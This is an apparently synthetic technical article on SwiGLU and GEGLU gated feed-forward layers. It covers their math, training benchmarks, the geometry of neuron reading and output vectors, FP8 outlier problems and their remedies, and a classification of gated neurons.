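# SwiGLU and GEGLU feed-forward layers and the analysis of their neurons

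## What a gated feed-forward layer is

A gated feed-forward layer is a component of the neural networks behind most current language models. It takes in one vector for each token of text, computes thousands of intermediate numbers from that vector, and combines them into a new vector of the original size. Each intermediate number is the product of a gate, which has been passed through a curved function, and a linear function of the input. SwiGLU and GEGLU, the two best-known versions, differ only in which curved function they use. The units that hold the intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons, and researchers studying what a language model computes internally have often started with them.

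### The residual stream and the ordinary layer

Transformer language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry one vector per token from the first layer to the last. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately. Both kinds of layer compute an update and add it to the vector, which is therefore a running total, usually called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts this vector into scores for the next token. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron as reading from the stream by taking dot products with it (strictly, with a normalised copy) and writing to it by adding a multiple of a fixed vector.

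Most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at roughly two-thirds. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) puts it above 80% for models with grouped-query attention, which uses fewer attention weights.

The original transformer of 2017 had a feed-forward layer with two matrices. Without its bias terms, which many later models drop, the layer is

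FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the input, a row vector of width d. W₁ turns it into h numbers, ReLU acts on each of them separately, and W₂ turns the h results back into a vector of width d. ReLU is an activation function, and two smoother ones have largely taken its place:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid

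For an input of 2, ReLU, GELU and SiLU return 2, 1.95 and 1.76. For an input of −1, they return 0, −0.16 and −0.27. GELU reaches a minimum of about −0.17 and SiLU a minimum of about −0.28, and both rise back towards zero as the input falls further. SiLU is also called Swish, although strictly Swish has an adjustable sharpness coefficient and SiLU is the case where it equals 1. Modern transformers typically use this setting, according to *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

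### Adding the gate

Dauphin, Fan, Auli and Grangier introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU, in 2016, for convolutional language models. Their layer computes two linear projections of the same input, squashes one of them into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid, and multiplies the two number by number. A value near 0 shuts the other branch off and a value near 1 lets it through, hence the word "gate". Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, carried the idea over to the transformer's feed-forward layer and swapped the sigmoid for other functions. With ⊙ for number-by-number multiplication, and W and V for the two matrices, the family is:

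- GLU: σ(xW) ⊙ xV
- bilinear: xW ⊙ xV
- ReGLU: ReLU(xW) ⊙ xV
- GEGLU: GELU(xW) ⊙ xV
- SwiGLU: SiLU(xW) ⊙ xV

The bilinear version has no activation function at all. Dauphin and colleagues had suggested it too, and credited it to Mnih and Hinton. In every version a third matrix carries the products back to the residual stream, so the full SwiGLU layer is

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂

Only the original GLU has a gate that scales the other branch by a factor between 0 and 1. SiLU and GELU have no upper limit, so a large gate value in SwiGLU or GEGLU amplifies the other branch.

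The matrix form hides the individual neurons. Arefin and colleagues write the layer as a sum over hidden units, which is the more useful form for anyone who wants to interpret it. Neuron i has three vectors of width d: a gate vector (column i of W), a linear vector (column i of V) and an output vector (row i of W₂). For an input x it computes

gᵢ = x · (gate vector i)

uᵢ = x · (linear vector i)

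aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ) × uᵢ

and the layer's output is the sum, over all neurons, of aᵢ times output vector i. The number g is the gate value, u is the linear value, and a is the neuron's activation. With g = 2 and u = 3, for example, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3, and the neuron adds 5.3 times its output vector to the residual stream. A GEGLU neuron does the same with GELU in place of SiLU. An ordinary ReLU neuron can add its output vector or add nothing; a gated neuron can also subtract it, because u can be negative.

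### Width, names and adoption

A third matrix adds parameters unless the layer has fewer hidden units. With input width d, an ordinary layer has two matrices and 4d hidden units, for 8d² weights. A gated layer with h hidden units has three matrices and 3dh weights. The totals are equal when h = 8d/3, two-thirds of the ordinary 4d. Shazeer followed this rule and cut 3,072 hidden units to 2,048 at an input width of 768. At an input width of 4,096, the rule gives about 10,900 hidden units instead of 16,384.

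Model builders have not kept to the two-thirds rule. Llama 3.1 8B has an input width of 4,096 and 14,336 hidden units in each layer, or about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers. The 1.08-billion-parameter Llama-style model in *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) has 8,192 hidden units for an input width of 2,048, a factor of four. Guo and colleagues give a factor of eight for Google's Gemma-7B. The rule is a convention for comparing architectures fairly, so a released model's hidden width has to be taken from its configuration.

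The same three sets of weights go by several names.

| Term | Shazeer | Guo and colleagues | Gerstner and Schütze | Arefin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate vector | column of W | Gate-Proj | gate weight vector | detector direction |
| linear vector | column of V | Up-Proj | linear input weight vector ("in") | value direction |
| output vector | row of W₂ | Down-Proj | output weight vector ("out") | output direction |

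Most published model code also uses the names gate, up and down, but it stores the down matrix transposed, so a neuron's output vector is a column of it. Papers use single letters inconsistently. Arefin and colleagues use u for the gate side, whereas *Prox* (2026), on skipping low-impact hidden units, uses it for the linear side.

SwiGLU became the default, and PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen are among the model families that adopted it (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*). Of the twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze study, the ten from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and Yi families use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use GEGLU. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which replace one wide feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts, and use a router to pick a few experts for each token. The experts are usually SwiGLU layers (*Confidence-Adaptive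 SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*).

One exception is NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 architecture, which uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², with no gate. Loshchilov and Ginsburg train models based on this architecture in *Training nGPT* (2026).

### Shazeer's comparison

The first evidence for SwiGLU and GEGLU came from a modest experiment. Shazeer trained the base version of T5, an encoder-decoder transformer with 12 layers on each side, to fill in missing spans of web text for 524,288 steps. He changed only the feed-forward layer between versions, using the two-thirds rule to keep parameters and computation equal. He also trained each version four times for 65,536 steps to measure how much results vary between runs. He compared the versions by log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The standard deviations of the short runs are in brackets.

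| Feed-forward layer | 65,536 steps | 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

The final perplexity was about 5.35 for ReLU and 5.12 for GEGLU, a reduction of about 4%. The difference between GEGLU and SwiGLU is too small to rank them. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, beat all three ungated layers. Its log-perplexity was 0.029 lower than ReLU's, while GEGLU's was 0.044 lower, so most of GEGLU's gain came from the multiplication and a smaller part from the activation function on the gate.

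After fine-tuning, SwiGLU averaged 74.56 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.76 for ReLU. On the older GLUE set, the averages were 84.36 for SwiGLU and 83.80 for ReLU. Shazeer fine-tuned each model once and called these results noisy. He credited the new layers' success to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation.

### Attempts to explain the gain

Few explanations appeared before 2026, and those published that year differ somewhat. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines training speed. It analyses a network with one hidden layer, in the limit where a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel, governs how the network learns. Each entry of the matrix is the dot product of two gradients, one for each of two training examples. Each gradient describes how the network's output on that example would respond to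 small changes in the weights. Gradient descent removes error along each eigenvector of the matrix at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so error along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues takes longest to remove. The number of training steps therefore grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

A gate multiplies each entry of the kernel by approximately the dot product of the two inputs divided by d. For random inputs of high dimension, this factor is close to 1 when the two inputs are the same and close to 0 when they differ. The gradients of different examples therefore overlap less, and the kernel's condition number shrinks by a factor on the order of d.

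The proof covers ReLU and ReGLU on Gaussian inputs, with networks of equal width, so the gated one has more parameters (though the hidden width drops out of the leading terms of the ratio). Lyu and colleagues also measured lower condition numbers after they put gated layers into GPT-2 and a vision transformer. Their theory predicts that the ungated network leads early in training and the gated one then overtakes it, and their experiments with small networks on synthetic data and handwritten digits matched this prediction. At equal training loss, gated and ungated models had nearly the same gap between training and test loss. On this account, gating mainly makes a model learn faster. Shazeer's figures are consistent with this, since GEGLU's lead over ReLU shrank from 0.055 in the short runs to 0.044 in the full ones, but two points are weak evidence for a trend.

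Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, instead examines what functions the layer can represent. When its ReLU gate is open, a gated neuron contributes the product of two linear functions, which is a quadratic, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron contributes a straight line. Fitting a smooth curve to a given accuracy takes fewer quadratic pieces than straight ones. For functions of one variable, Queiruga derives an error that falls as P⁻³ with the number of parameters P, compared with P⁻² for the ordinary layer, so doubling the parameters cuts the error by a factor of eight instead of four. Fits with up to 50 neurons gave exponents of −3.12 and −2.18 respectively. With more input variables, the error fell more slowly for both layers, and on a dataset of California house prices both exponents were −0.09. Queiruga acknowledges that the effect may not dominate in large models on real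 data.

Arefin and colleagues work out which targets benefit from a second reading vector. Their point of comparison is a neuron that multiplies a value by itself, as squared ReLU does. For a bilinear neuron, the identity

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

turns the product into one positive square minus another. A target such as x₁² − x₂² therefore needs one neuron with separate gate and linear vectors, or two that square a single value. For x₁² + x₂² both designs need two. In general, a quadratic target with p positive and n negative eigenvalues takes max(p, n) neurons of the first kind and p + n of the second. These counts are exact for quadratics. For SwiGLU they apply to each term of its Taylor expansion separately, and they give only a lower limit on the width that the whole function needs.

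Ge, Yang and Nie tested the effect of SiLU's unlimited growth at large positive gate values. They replaced SiLU with a multiple of tanh(g) · sech(g), which peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back toward zero. They trained paired models with 9 and 30 million parameters, using three seeds at each size and giving both models in a pair the same starting weights and data order. Compared with SwiGLU, the replacement had 0.11% lower validation loss at the smaller size and 0.12% higher loss at the larger one. But trained SwiGLU models depended heavily on large gate values. Setting the gate to zero wherever g exceeded 0.88 raised their loss by 0.40 at 9 million parameters and by 0.96 at 30 million. In the larger SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate values exceeded 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared activation.

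A network can thus come to rely on a feature of the gate that it could have been trained without, at least at sizes far below those of production models. The result also fits poorly with Queiruga's account, because a gate that closes again does not leave a quadratic piece. Near zero, though, both gates are roughly linear, so the neuron computes roughly a scaled version of gu, the bilinear product that had already done well in Shazeer's table.

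It is also unclear whether every neuron should have a gate. *ParGLU* (Ge, 2026) divides each expert's parameters equally between a SwiGLU branch and an ungated squared-ReLU branch. At 75 million and 152 million parameters, the mixed experts had lower validation loss than pure SwiGLU in all three seeds, by averages of 0.020 and 0.025 respectively. At 30 million parameters, they did worse in two of three seeds. In a single-seed test at 75 million parameters, experts with no gates had a loss 0.016 lower than SwiGLU's, but SwiGLU's own three seeds differed by more than that. The paper is a single-author preprint, and each run used about a billion training tokens, far too few to cast serious doubt on the standard design.

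### Terms for what neurons represent

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture singles out. The neurons of a feed-forward layer form one because the activation function and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector of hidden values changes what the layer computes. Even a bilinear layer, which has no activation function, has a privileged basis because of the multiplication. By design, the residual stream has no privileged basis, or nearly none, because the matrices that read from it and write to it could absorb a rotation.

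Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, although a privileged basis gives some reason to hope that a single neuron stands for a single concept. Researchers have therefore trained auxiliary networks to find better units, called features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network that takes an activation vector from the model and rebuilds it from a few active features. A transcoder is also wide and sparse, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

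## How the gate and the linear branch combine in one neuron

Since SiLU(g) is g × σ(g), a SwiGLU neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) × gu

The neuron multiplies its gate value g by its linear value and scales the product by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on g. In SwiGLU, this number is σ(g), which is 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 at gate values of −3, 0 and 3. GEGLU uses Φ(g) instead, which is 0.001, 0.5 and 0.999 at the same gate values. In both, the neuron's output is close to the full product when g is large and positive, close to half the product when g is near zero, and close to zero when g is very negative.

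### The four sign cases

The scaling number is always positive, so the activation has the same sign as gu. Two possible signs for g and two for u make four sign cases:

| Gate value g | Linear value u | SwiGLU activation | GEGLU activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.99 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.99 | subtracts it strongly |
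| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.32 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | adds it weakly |

The activations in the bottom rows are small because SiLU never falls below −0.28 and GELU never falls below −0.17. SiLU reaches its minimum at g ≈ −1.28, where its derivative is zero (1 + eᵍ = −g), and GELU reaches its minimum at g ≈ −0.75. A SwiGLU activation with a negative gate value is therefore at most 0.28 times the size of u. With a negative gate value, a SwiGLU neuron would need a linear value above 20 in size to reach 5.72, and a GEGLU neuron would need one above 35 to reach 5.99. GELU also approaches zero faster as g becomes more negative. At g = −3 it returns −0.004, while SiLU still returns −0.14.

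Whether activations from negative gate values are negligible depends on how large they are relative to those from positive gate values. For a fixed u, gate values of g and −g give SwiGLU activations whose sizes differ by a factor of eᵍ. That factor is 20 at g = 3 but only 2.7 at g = 1 and 1.6 at g = 0.5. If a neuron's gate value stays near zero, the signs of g and u barely affect the size of its activation. Gerstner and Schütze describe one neuron whose behavior changes when its gate value is weakly negative.

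The activation alone does not show which signs g and u had. A value of 0.54 can come from g = −1 and u = −2 or from g = 0.44 and u = 2, which reflect quite different states of the residual stream. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons and argues that looking at positive activations is not enough, because the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

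### Which signs and sizes are conventions

Reversing both the linear vector and the output vector of any set of neurons leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In each neuron, reversing the linear vector changes u to −u for every input, and so changes a to −a. With the output vector also reversed, the neuron adds (−a) × (−output vector) to the residual stream, the same as before.

So whether a neuron adds a given direction by activating positively or negatively is an arbitrary result of training. The description "this neuron activates positively on dates" is meaningful only together with the sign of the output vector.

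Flipping the signs of both the linear and output vectors leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The cosine between these two vectors also stays the same, but the gate vector's cosine with each of them changes sign. Individually, these two cosines are therefore informative only in their absolute values, although their product stays the same. Gerstner and Schütze base their classes of neurons on this observation.

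The activation's size is partly a convention too. If the linear vector doubles in length and the output vector halves, the activation doubles and the contribution stays the same. Shi and Fu (2026) note both freedoms in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, because they limit what anyone can learn about a layer's weights from its inputs and outputs. Because of this scaling, an activation of 5 in one neuron need not matter more than an activation of 2 in another. Multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's output vector makes the comparison fair.

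The gate vector has neither freedom, because g passes through a curve that is neither symmetric nor straight.

Multiplying an ungated ReLU neuron's reading vector by a positive number and dividing its output vector by the same number doesn't change what the neuron contributes. Reversing the reading vector, however, makes the neuron respond to the opposite inputs, and no change to the output vector can undo that. A ReLU neuron is active exactly when its activation is positive, and methods designed for ReLU models could rely on this.

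### An even half and an odd half

The sigmoid has another form, σ(g) = ½(1 + tanh(g/2)). Substituting it gives

a = ½gu(1 + tanh(g/2)) = ½gu + ½gu · tanh(g/2)

Consider what happens when the layer's input x changes to −x. If the layer has no bias terms, g and u both change sign, so gu stays the same. The hyperbolic tangent changes sign when its argument does. The first term is therefore identical at x and −x (it is even), and the second term reverses (it is odd). Adding the activations at the two inputs cancels the odd terms:

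a(x) + a(−x) = gu

Suppose that at input x, a SwiGLU neuron's gate pre-activation is g = 3 and its linear branch gives u = 2. Its activation is then 5.715. At −x, g = −3 and u = −2, and the activation is 0.285. The two activations sum to 6, which is 3 × 2.

The identity also holds for GEGLU, because the argument only requires the scaling numbers at g and −g to add up to 1. GELU's scaling number, Φ(g) = ½(1 + erf(g/√2)), meets this condition because the error function erf is odd, like tanh. The hard on-off switch in ReGLU also meets it.

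An ungated ReLU neuron computes ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, so its odd part, ½z, is linear, and its even part is ½|z|. Across the layer, the linear parts add up to multiplication by a single matrix, and only the absolute values are non-linear. A gated neuron has no linear part. Its even part is a product of two linear functions, and its odd part is the same product times a correction.

The same split applies to the whole layer, because the layer is a sum over neurons. Adding a SwiGLU layer's outputs at x and −x gives exactly what a bilinear layer with the same weights would compute at x. This half of the SwiGLU layer is a set of quadratic functions that one can read directly from the weights, while the other half still depends on tanh. In each neuron, the two halves are nearly equal and add up to about gu where g is large and positive, and they nearly cancel where g is very negative. The split is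 a mathematical property of the layer, and real text may never produce both x and −x.

Shi and Fu use the split into even and odd parts to reconstruct the weights of isolated layers from their outputs on chosen inputs. Reversing a gate vector flips the sign of the even part and leaves the odd part unchanged. The difference between the outputs at x and −x contains only the odd part, so it can't be used to determine the sign of each gate vector. They recover the signs from the sum of the two outputs, which contains only the even part.

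### The input direction that drives a neuron hardest

A ReLU neuron activates most strongly, among inputs of a given length, when the input points along its reading vector. Fixing the length is reasonable because a normalisation step before the feed-forward layer gives all inputs about the same length. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, which raises the question of whether one direction can still represent both.

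Write p and q for the gate and linear vectors after scaling each to length 1, and c for the cosine between them. At large g the activation is close to gu, which is proportional to (p · x)(q · x). The identity behind Arefin and colleagues' neuron counts turns this product into a difference of squares:

(p · x)(q · x) = ¼((p + q) · x)² − ¼((p − q) · x)²

The vectors p + q and p − q are at right angles, because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. For an input of length 1, the product therefore reaches its maximum of (1 + c)/2 when the input points along p + q, and its minimum of −(1 − c)/2 when the input points along p − q. These extremes are ½ and −½ for orthogonal reading vectors. For parallel ones they are 1 and 0, so a neuron with parallel reading vectors has only one sign of activation.

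The product is the same at x and −x, so on its own it does not distinguish p − q from q − p. The gate does, since a large activation needs positive g. The effective encoders, meaning the single directions that best produce a large activation of each sign, are therefore

- for positive activations, gate plus linear (p + q)
- for negative activations, gate minus linear (p − q)

This derivation replaced SiLU with a straight line, but the error is small even at modest gate values. Including σ(g) moves the best direction slightly towards the gate vector, because a larger g also increases σ(g). If the reading vectors are orthogonal, setting the derivative to zero shows that this shift is always less than four degrees.

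Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, arrive at nearly the same result through the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest. At large g the gradient is approximately

u × (gate vector) + g × (linear vector)

When g and u are of similar size, the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to its input points along the linear weight vector plus the gate weight vector if u is positive, and along the linear vector minus the gate vector if u is negative. These two directions are called the neuron's positive and negative effective encoders. Every neuron is therefore treated as two features, one for each sign of its activation (a sign-split neuron).

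Their negative encoder has the opposite sign from the one derived above. Moving along the gradient raises the activation, so the input that makes it strongly negative points against the gradient. With orthogonal reading vectors of length 1, the input 3 × (gate − linear) gives g = 3, u = −3 and an activation of −8.57, while 3 × (linear − gate) gives g = −3, u = 3 and an activation of only −0.43. A detector for negative activations therefore has to use gate minus linear. This sign error doesn't affect comparisons that use the absolute value of the cosine.

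Shabalin and Piotrowski also add and subtract the vectors without normalising them. This gives the same directions as the normalised version when the gate and linear vectors are equally long. When their lengths differ, the unnormalised directions depend on how scale is divided between the linear and output vectors. Doubling the linear vector and halving the output vector changes neither the neuron's function nor the direction of the normalised sum, but it rotates the unnormalised sum towards the linear vector, by 18 degrees if the gate and linear vectors began orthogonal and equally long.

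The lengths also matter for their claim that the two effective encoders are approximately orthogonal because the gate and linear vectors are. The encoders are the sum and difference of the linear and gate vectors, so their dot product is the squared length of the linear vector minus the squared length of the gate vector. This is zero when the lengths match, whatever the angle between the gate and linear vectors. If those vectors are orthogonal but one is twice as long as the other, the encoders have a cosine of magnitude 0.6.

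Shabalin and Piotrowski examined Gemma 3 4B, a GEGLU model, to see whether neurons in a real model operate in the range where these directions matter. They report that a neuron's activations cluster tightly around zero, with heavy tails on both sides. A mixture of Laplace distributions fits the activations of the neuron they plot better than a Gaussian does. The large activations fall into two groups that are about equally common. Both have positive g, but u is strongly positive in one and strongly negative in the other. Negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski then sampled 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 and averaged the encoder directions over each neuron's high activations. The averages roughly matched the predicted sum and difference.

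The equal split between signs need not hold for every neuron. In case studies of six late-layer neurons from OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the largest activation of one sign was often much larger than the largest of the other, and often easier to interpret. These neurons were chosen for interpretability, so they are not a representative sample. Still, splitting every neuron by sign will sometimes produce one clear feature and one that is weak or hard to interpret.

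### Double checking

In the twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze measured, the absolute cosine between a neuron's gate and linear vectors is mostly close to zero, so the second vector usually reads something the first does not. But they also found neurons whose two vectors seemed to detect the same thing, which they call double checking. One OLMo-7B neuron promotes the word *well* when both vectors indicate that *well* is already a likely next word. In their sample, it activated most strongly on *Oh* in the phrase *Oh, well*.

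Two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). In a double-checking neuron, the direction for *well* corresponds to (1, 1), and the neuron's positive effective encoder lies in that same direction.

Gerstner and Schütze argue that this arrangement makes detection more precise. If both reading vectors are (1, 0), the neuron activates whenever the first coordinate is positive, which covers half of all inputs. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which covers a quarter of inputs. More generally, when the angle between the vectors is θ degrees, both have a positive dot product with the input for (180 − θ)/360 of all input directions.

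By the product formula, the response is sharper when the two reading vectors are orthogonal than when they are parallel. Rotating an input 30 degrees away from the positive effective encoder, within the plane of the reading vectors, reduces the response to 50% of its peak if the vectors are orthogonal and 75% if they are parallel. At 45 degrees, the figures are 0% and 50%.

This sharpening works only within that plane. If the input turns towards any of the thousands of directions outside it, g and u shrink together, and the response falls off exactly as it would with parallel vectors. In the rest of the half-space where g is positive, u is negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector as strongly as it would add it for a positive u of the same size. Double checking therefore removes false positives partly by turning them into negative activations, which have to be useful or at least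 harmless.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the benefit of double checking explains why so many neurons have nearly orthogonal reading vectors. The cosines alone are weak evidence for this, because unrelated vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. With 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. Every pair of orthogonal vectors also has a direction midway between them, but in the neurons they studied by hand, this direction corresponded to something recognisable, such as a particular next word, which is more informative. How common this is across all neurons is unknown.

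### When the reading vectors line up

Neurons whose gate and linear vectors are parallel are rare, but they have attracted attention because they can disrupt training. If the two vectors are identical, then u = g and the activation is σ(g) × g², which is 8.6 at g = 3, about 100 at g = 10 and about 900 at g = 30. An ungated SiLU neuron would output only about 30 at g = 30.

Orthogonal reading vectors still allow quadratic growth, since gu quadruples when an input along the effective encoder doubles, but they roughly halve the maximum activation compared with parallel vectors. Suppose that the input width is 4,096 and that both reading vectors have length 1. Normalised inputs then have a length of about 64, and a random one gives values of g and u around 1 in size. The maximum activation is about 64 for a ReLU neuron, 2,048 for a gated neuron with orthogonal reading vectors and 4,096 for one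 with parallel vectors. Alignment also makes large products much more frequent, because a single strong direction in the input raises g and u together.

Such values cause problems when training in FP8, a format that speeds up training by using only 8 bits per number. The FP8 version usually chosen for weights and activations can only represent values up to ±448, and the parallel neuron above exceeds this limit at g ≈ 21. Training software rescales numbers to fit, but a common method sets the scale from recent steps, so a sudden spike overflows.

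Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, traced a failure of this kind to SwiGLU. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture in FP8, and the loss diverged after roughly 200 billion tokens. Earlier FP8 work had stopped at 100 billion. The same model trained normally in BF16, a 16-bit format with a far wider range. In a neuron that produced outliers, the gate and linear vectors had almost no correlation at 8 billion tokens, but their correlation rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion. The vectors grew longer at about the same time. Other outlier neurons developed strong negative correlations, which give large negative activations. When the researchers kept only the neuron activations in BF16, the divergence disappeared, which is good evidence that the overflow happened in the neuron's product.

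They also offer a proof that training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, leads to alignment. It examines a point where training has settled and all gradients are zero. It assumes that every training example leaves the gate fully open or fully shut, so that σ(g) is 1 or 0. Setting the gradients to zero then gives a pair of equations:

linear vector = A × (gate vector)

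gate vector = A × (linear vector)

Here A is a symmetric matrix built from the training inputs. Adding and subtracting the equations shows that A leaves the sum of the two vectors unchanged and flips the sign of their difference. Fishman and colleagues conclude that the vectors must be equal or opposite.

That last step does not follow, because a symmetric matrix can have both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, and then the sum and the difference can both be non-zero. For example, a neuron can fit the target x₁² − x₂² with reading vectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors are orthogonal, yet they satisfy both equations on data distributed symmetrically in x₁ and x₂. The equations do force the two vectors to have equal length, which would make the normalised and unnormalised effective encoders coincide.

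The assumption about the gate is also only partly checked. Fishman and colleagues report that the absolute value of g exceeded 1 on about 99% of tokens in the outlier neuron. At g = 1, however, the sigmoid still has a slope of 0.20, not far below its maximum of 0.25. Training therefore does not necessarily produce alignment, although they observed it in certain neurons and weight decay may encourage it. The near-zero cosines that Gerstner and Schütze found in most neurons fit this weaker claim much better than the claim that training must end in alignment.

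### Remedies for outliers

Smooth-SwiGLU, Fishman and colleagues' own remedy, multiplies each neuron's linear branch by a scaling factor before rounding to FP8, then divides the factor out after the last matrix. This leaves the function unchanged apart from rounding, and after training the factors can be merged into the weights so that they add no computation. With this change and an FP8 optimiser, the 7-billion-parameter model trained without diverging and matched the BF16 model on downstream tests (68.37 and 68.30 on HellaSwag, for instance), with up to about 34% higher throughput. The outlier neurons remain, because the method changes only their numerical representation.

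Later work disputes how much the gate is responsible for outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites findings that gated layers in general amplify outliers, as do designs that normalise the input before each layer. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found values above 1,000 in most layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small SwiGLU model. The values stayed that large when they replaced the input text with random noise, but values in a randomly initialised copy of the model stayed below 10. The large values must therefore come more from the trained weights than from particular words.

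Liang and colleagues also found extreme values in a vision transformer with ordinary, ungated layers. They attributed one value of 880 to alignment between the layer's first matrix, its second matrix and the input. The predicted value from the main direction alone was 884. Since outliers can arise without a gate, parallel reading vectors are better seen as amplifying them than as their only source.

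Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss without changing the architecture. It divides each value in the residual stream by 3 and raises the result to the fourth power, so ordinary values add little to the loss and extreme values add a lot. In FP8, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a perplexity of 19.3 with the penalty and 169.8 without it. The penalty also reduced the largest activation during training from 823 to 17. However, GPT-2 has no gates, so the experiment does not test the case that Fishman and colleagues described. The penalty also applies to the residual stream rather than to neuron activations, and a neuron with a short output vector can have a very large activation while adding little to the stream.

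Other designers have changed the neuron's function. SwiGLU-Clip, a variant from 2025, limits the size of the linear value and caps the gate. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, object that a hard limit may discard useful information, and propose a gate that grows more slowly. For positive g, they replace SiLU(g) with

g^(3/(√g + 1)) × σ(g)

This gate agrees with SiLU at g = 1 and g = 4. It peaks at about 5.3 near g = 13 and then falls slowly towards 1, so only the linear value keeps growing. When g and u are both 30, the activation is about 145, compared with 900 for SiLU. Jiang and colleagues motivate the design by treating SwiGLU as a function of one variable that approaches x². This is the case where the reading vectors are parallel, which is the worst case.

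The comparisons of PowLU with SwiGLU used mixture-of-experts models. In models with 26 million to 368 million active parameters, the two loss curves almost coincided. At 7.9 billion total parameters and 600 billion training tokens, PowLU scored higher on 14 of 17 benchmarks, in several cases by a small fraction of a point. At 124 billion parameters, the two also performed comparably.

The evidence on stability is less clear. In large FP8 runs with SwiGLU, the loss jumped suddenly, mainly after 76,200 steps. SwiGLU-Clip delayed the jumps but did not prevent them, and Jiang and colleagues report a more stable run with PowLU. But they introduced each replacement partway through a SwiGLU run, so the comparison is better evidence of how a trained network responds to a new gate than of how the designs behave from the start of training. A SwiGLU run in BF16 was stable and had a lower loss than any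 of the FP8 runs.

Capping the gate may do little harm. Ge and colleagues, who found that removing large gate values badly damaged trained SwiGLU models, also tried capping the gate on the positive side. This raised the loss by 0.03 in the smaller models and by 0.12 in the larger ones, roughly a tenth of the damage from removal. At these small sizes, whether the gate was open mattered much more than how far.

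The identity a(x) + a(−x) = gu does not hold for SwiGLU-Clip and PowLU, because their gates do not satisfy the condition it requires. Once the gate stops growing, the activation depends mainly on u. The input that activates such a neuron most strongly then lies closer to the linear vector than to the midpoint between the gate and linear vectors, so effective encoders derived for SwiGLU would need correcting before use on these models.

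## What a gated neuron writes compared with what it reads

A neuron that writes the direction it reads strengthens something already in the residual stream, one that writes the opposite direction weakens it, and one that writes at right angles adds something different. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons on this basis, using only the cosines among each neuron's gate, linear and output vectors. The method needs no text and takes less than a minute per model on one graphics card.

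### The six classes

An ungated neuron has one reading vector, so three classes would be enough to describe whether its output vector points in the same direction, the opposite direction or neither. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, which gives six classes. To define them, Gerstner and Schütze use the signed cosine between the linear and output vectors and the absolute cosine between the gate and output vectors, because the sign of the second cosine is only a convention. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5.

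| Class | Linear–output cosine | Gate–output cosine (absolute) | Gate–linear cosine in typical members (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
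| orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | any |

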